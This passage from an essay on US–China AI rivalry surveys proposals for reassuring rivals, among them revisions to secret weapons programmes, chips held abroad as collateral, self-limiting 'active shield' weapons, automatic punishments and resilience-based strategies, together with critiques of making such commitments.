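If the Pentagon issues a new rule for AI weapons, rivals may infer that it has such weapons. Patell and Guest warn that changes to special access programmes could make a rival think new weapons were near, and lead it to speed up its own work or even attack. They see a similar risk in revising Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ding found the same problem with laboratories' safety warnings, which can reveal progress as well as danger.

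Patell and Guest think the benefits of changing the secret programmes probably outweigh the risk. A new procedure would be fairly weak evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, because it could just as easily relate to an ordinary new weapon. The government could weaken the inference further by applying the procedure to all secret programmes, not only those involving AI, and by adopting it early, because a procedure introduced during a crisis would be much more alarming.

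Directive 3000.09 is now poorly suited to reassuring rivals, because they would probably see the revision Trump ordered as part of his push to adopt military AI faster.

### Chips abroad and weapons that cannot attack first

Patell and Guest think a government might consider more drastic steps if the risk of war became severe. One is a reducible cost, in which the government places something valuable in escrow and a third party holds it until the government has kept its promise. If the United States put money in escrow, however, it could behave well until it got the money back and then attack.

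AI chips could avoid this problem. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them over the internet for as long as it liked. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive American government might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its main target, which is harder than attacking one country.

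The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance. They also become obsolete quickly, so the United States would need to keep sending new ones. China would have to believe that the host country would dare to act against the most powerful country, and the United States would have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause. Few countries are likely to meet both conditions.

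Another idea is the active shield, a weapon with built-in limits that stop its owner from using it to attack first. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the concept in the 1980s. A simple version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. A more flexible weapon would have to detect whether an attack had begun, so its owner might trick it into firing first, or an enemy might trick it into staying locked during a real attack. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the American arsenal and the rival could check that nobody had removed the limits or built replacements without them.

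The third idea is an automatic punishment. Sensors that detected an American first strike might, for example, cut power to important American military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A diplomatic process gives people time to argue about the evidence, but an automatic switch would not, so an enemy that fooled it could disable American data centres just when the country needed them.

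Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today that the United States would give up so much control, and far from obvious that it should.

### Relying on resilience

Mazarr thinks fear of sudden defeat by superintelligence is exaggerated. He expects the technology to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and he expects discoveries to take years to affect factories and armies. On this view, neither country will face a single moment when it must attack or be overpowered. Writing in February 2026, he also noted that most reports on official Chinese thinking described the competition as gradual. Amodei's claim that AI has since greatly accelerated its own development makes a sudden jump more plausible, though laboratory progress would still take time to change the military balance.

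Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States could adopt its half of that commitment as official doctrine. It would also gather better intelligence on AI progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents. He considers this preparation the most important part. It includes protecting power grids and networks, practising recovery from disasters, and hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities.

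Mazarr wants a state to promise not to sabotage a rival that is catching up or pulling ahead, while Patell and Guest want a state that has won the AI race to promise not to destroy the loser. A leading state could make both promises. The first is easier to test, because a rival would often notice an attack on its data centres, although it might not be able to prove who was responsible.

Resilience also makes Mazarr's strategy less dependent on trust. If China knew that it could not cripple American AI, and that the United States could retaliate after any attack, it would have less reason to attack. But the defences are expensive, and the money is spent even if no one attacks. Mueller points out that they may achieve little if weak points remain, because an attacker can target those.

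Hiding American data centres also makes it harder to reassure a rival. If the rival cannot find them, it cannot sabotage them, but it also cannot rule out a secret project, which it would need to do, among other things, before relying on an American promise about AI models. Hendrycks and Khoja would add that heavy protection may itself look like preparation for dominance. Backup power, spare equipment and better network security are less provocative because they help a country recover without hiding what it has.

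In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI weapons as they appear. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow anyone down. Its goal is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever route the technology takes, and to keep its options open afterwards.

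This approach has the advantage of needing no reply from China. A RAND study suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could help a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. If that is right, a resilient state also has less reason to worry about its rival's progress. But resilience at home does not reassure a rival that fears American power, and new defences against that rival's weapons could alarm it further. Patell and Guest's promise addresses a rival's reason for attacking, though Frelinger and Mueller's strategy protects the United States better against an attack.

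### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Critics may object that the United States should not make concessions to adversaries, especially by giving up the rewards of a lead it has earned. Patell and Guest reply that the promise is meant to serve American interests by making a ruinous war less likely. They cite the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximise its chance of winning a war with the Soviet Union. To make the promise, a government need only judge that the ability to destroy its rivals is not worth the risk of a preventive war.

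If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, the promise gives up very little, because the United States could not safely destroy China anyway. If he is wrong, the United States gives up something real, but China has much more reason to attack without the promise. A critic could still argue that the possibility of dominance gives Washington useful leverage even if it never intends to act on it, but that leverage comes from the same fear that might start a war.

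The promise also requires the United States to give up less than some alternatives would. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford considers a choice between racing on under threat of Chinese strikes and negotiating a slower pace for both countries. A promise about use would let American companies keep working at full speed. Patell and Guest's defence is therefore strongest for public commitments and new laws, which leave American power intact. It is weaker for chips held abroad or weapons that an enemy might trick into locking themselves, because a mistake with either could leave the country exposed.

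They also acknowledge the danger that a government able to bind itself convincingly may face pressure to do so on other matters. China might ask for a promise not to use AI to defend Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory. A general pledge to respect sovereignty would therefore leave it unclear whether the United States could use AI in the most dangerous dispute between the two countries. Washington would do better to name the acts it rules out, such as a disarming first strike or the use of AI to overthrow the Chinese government.
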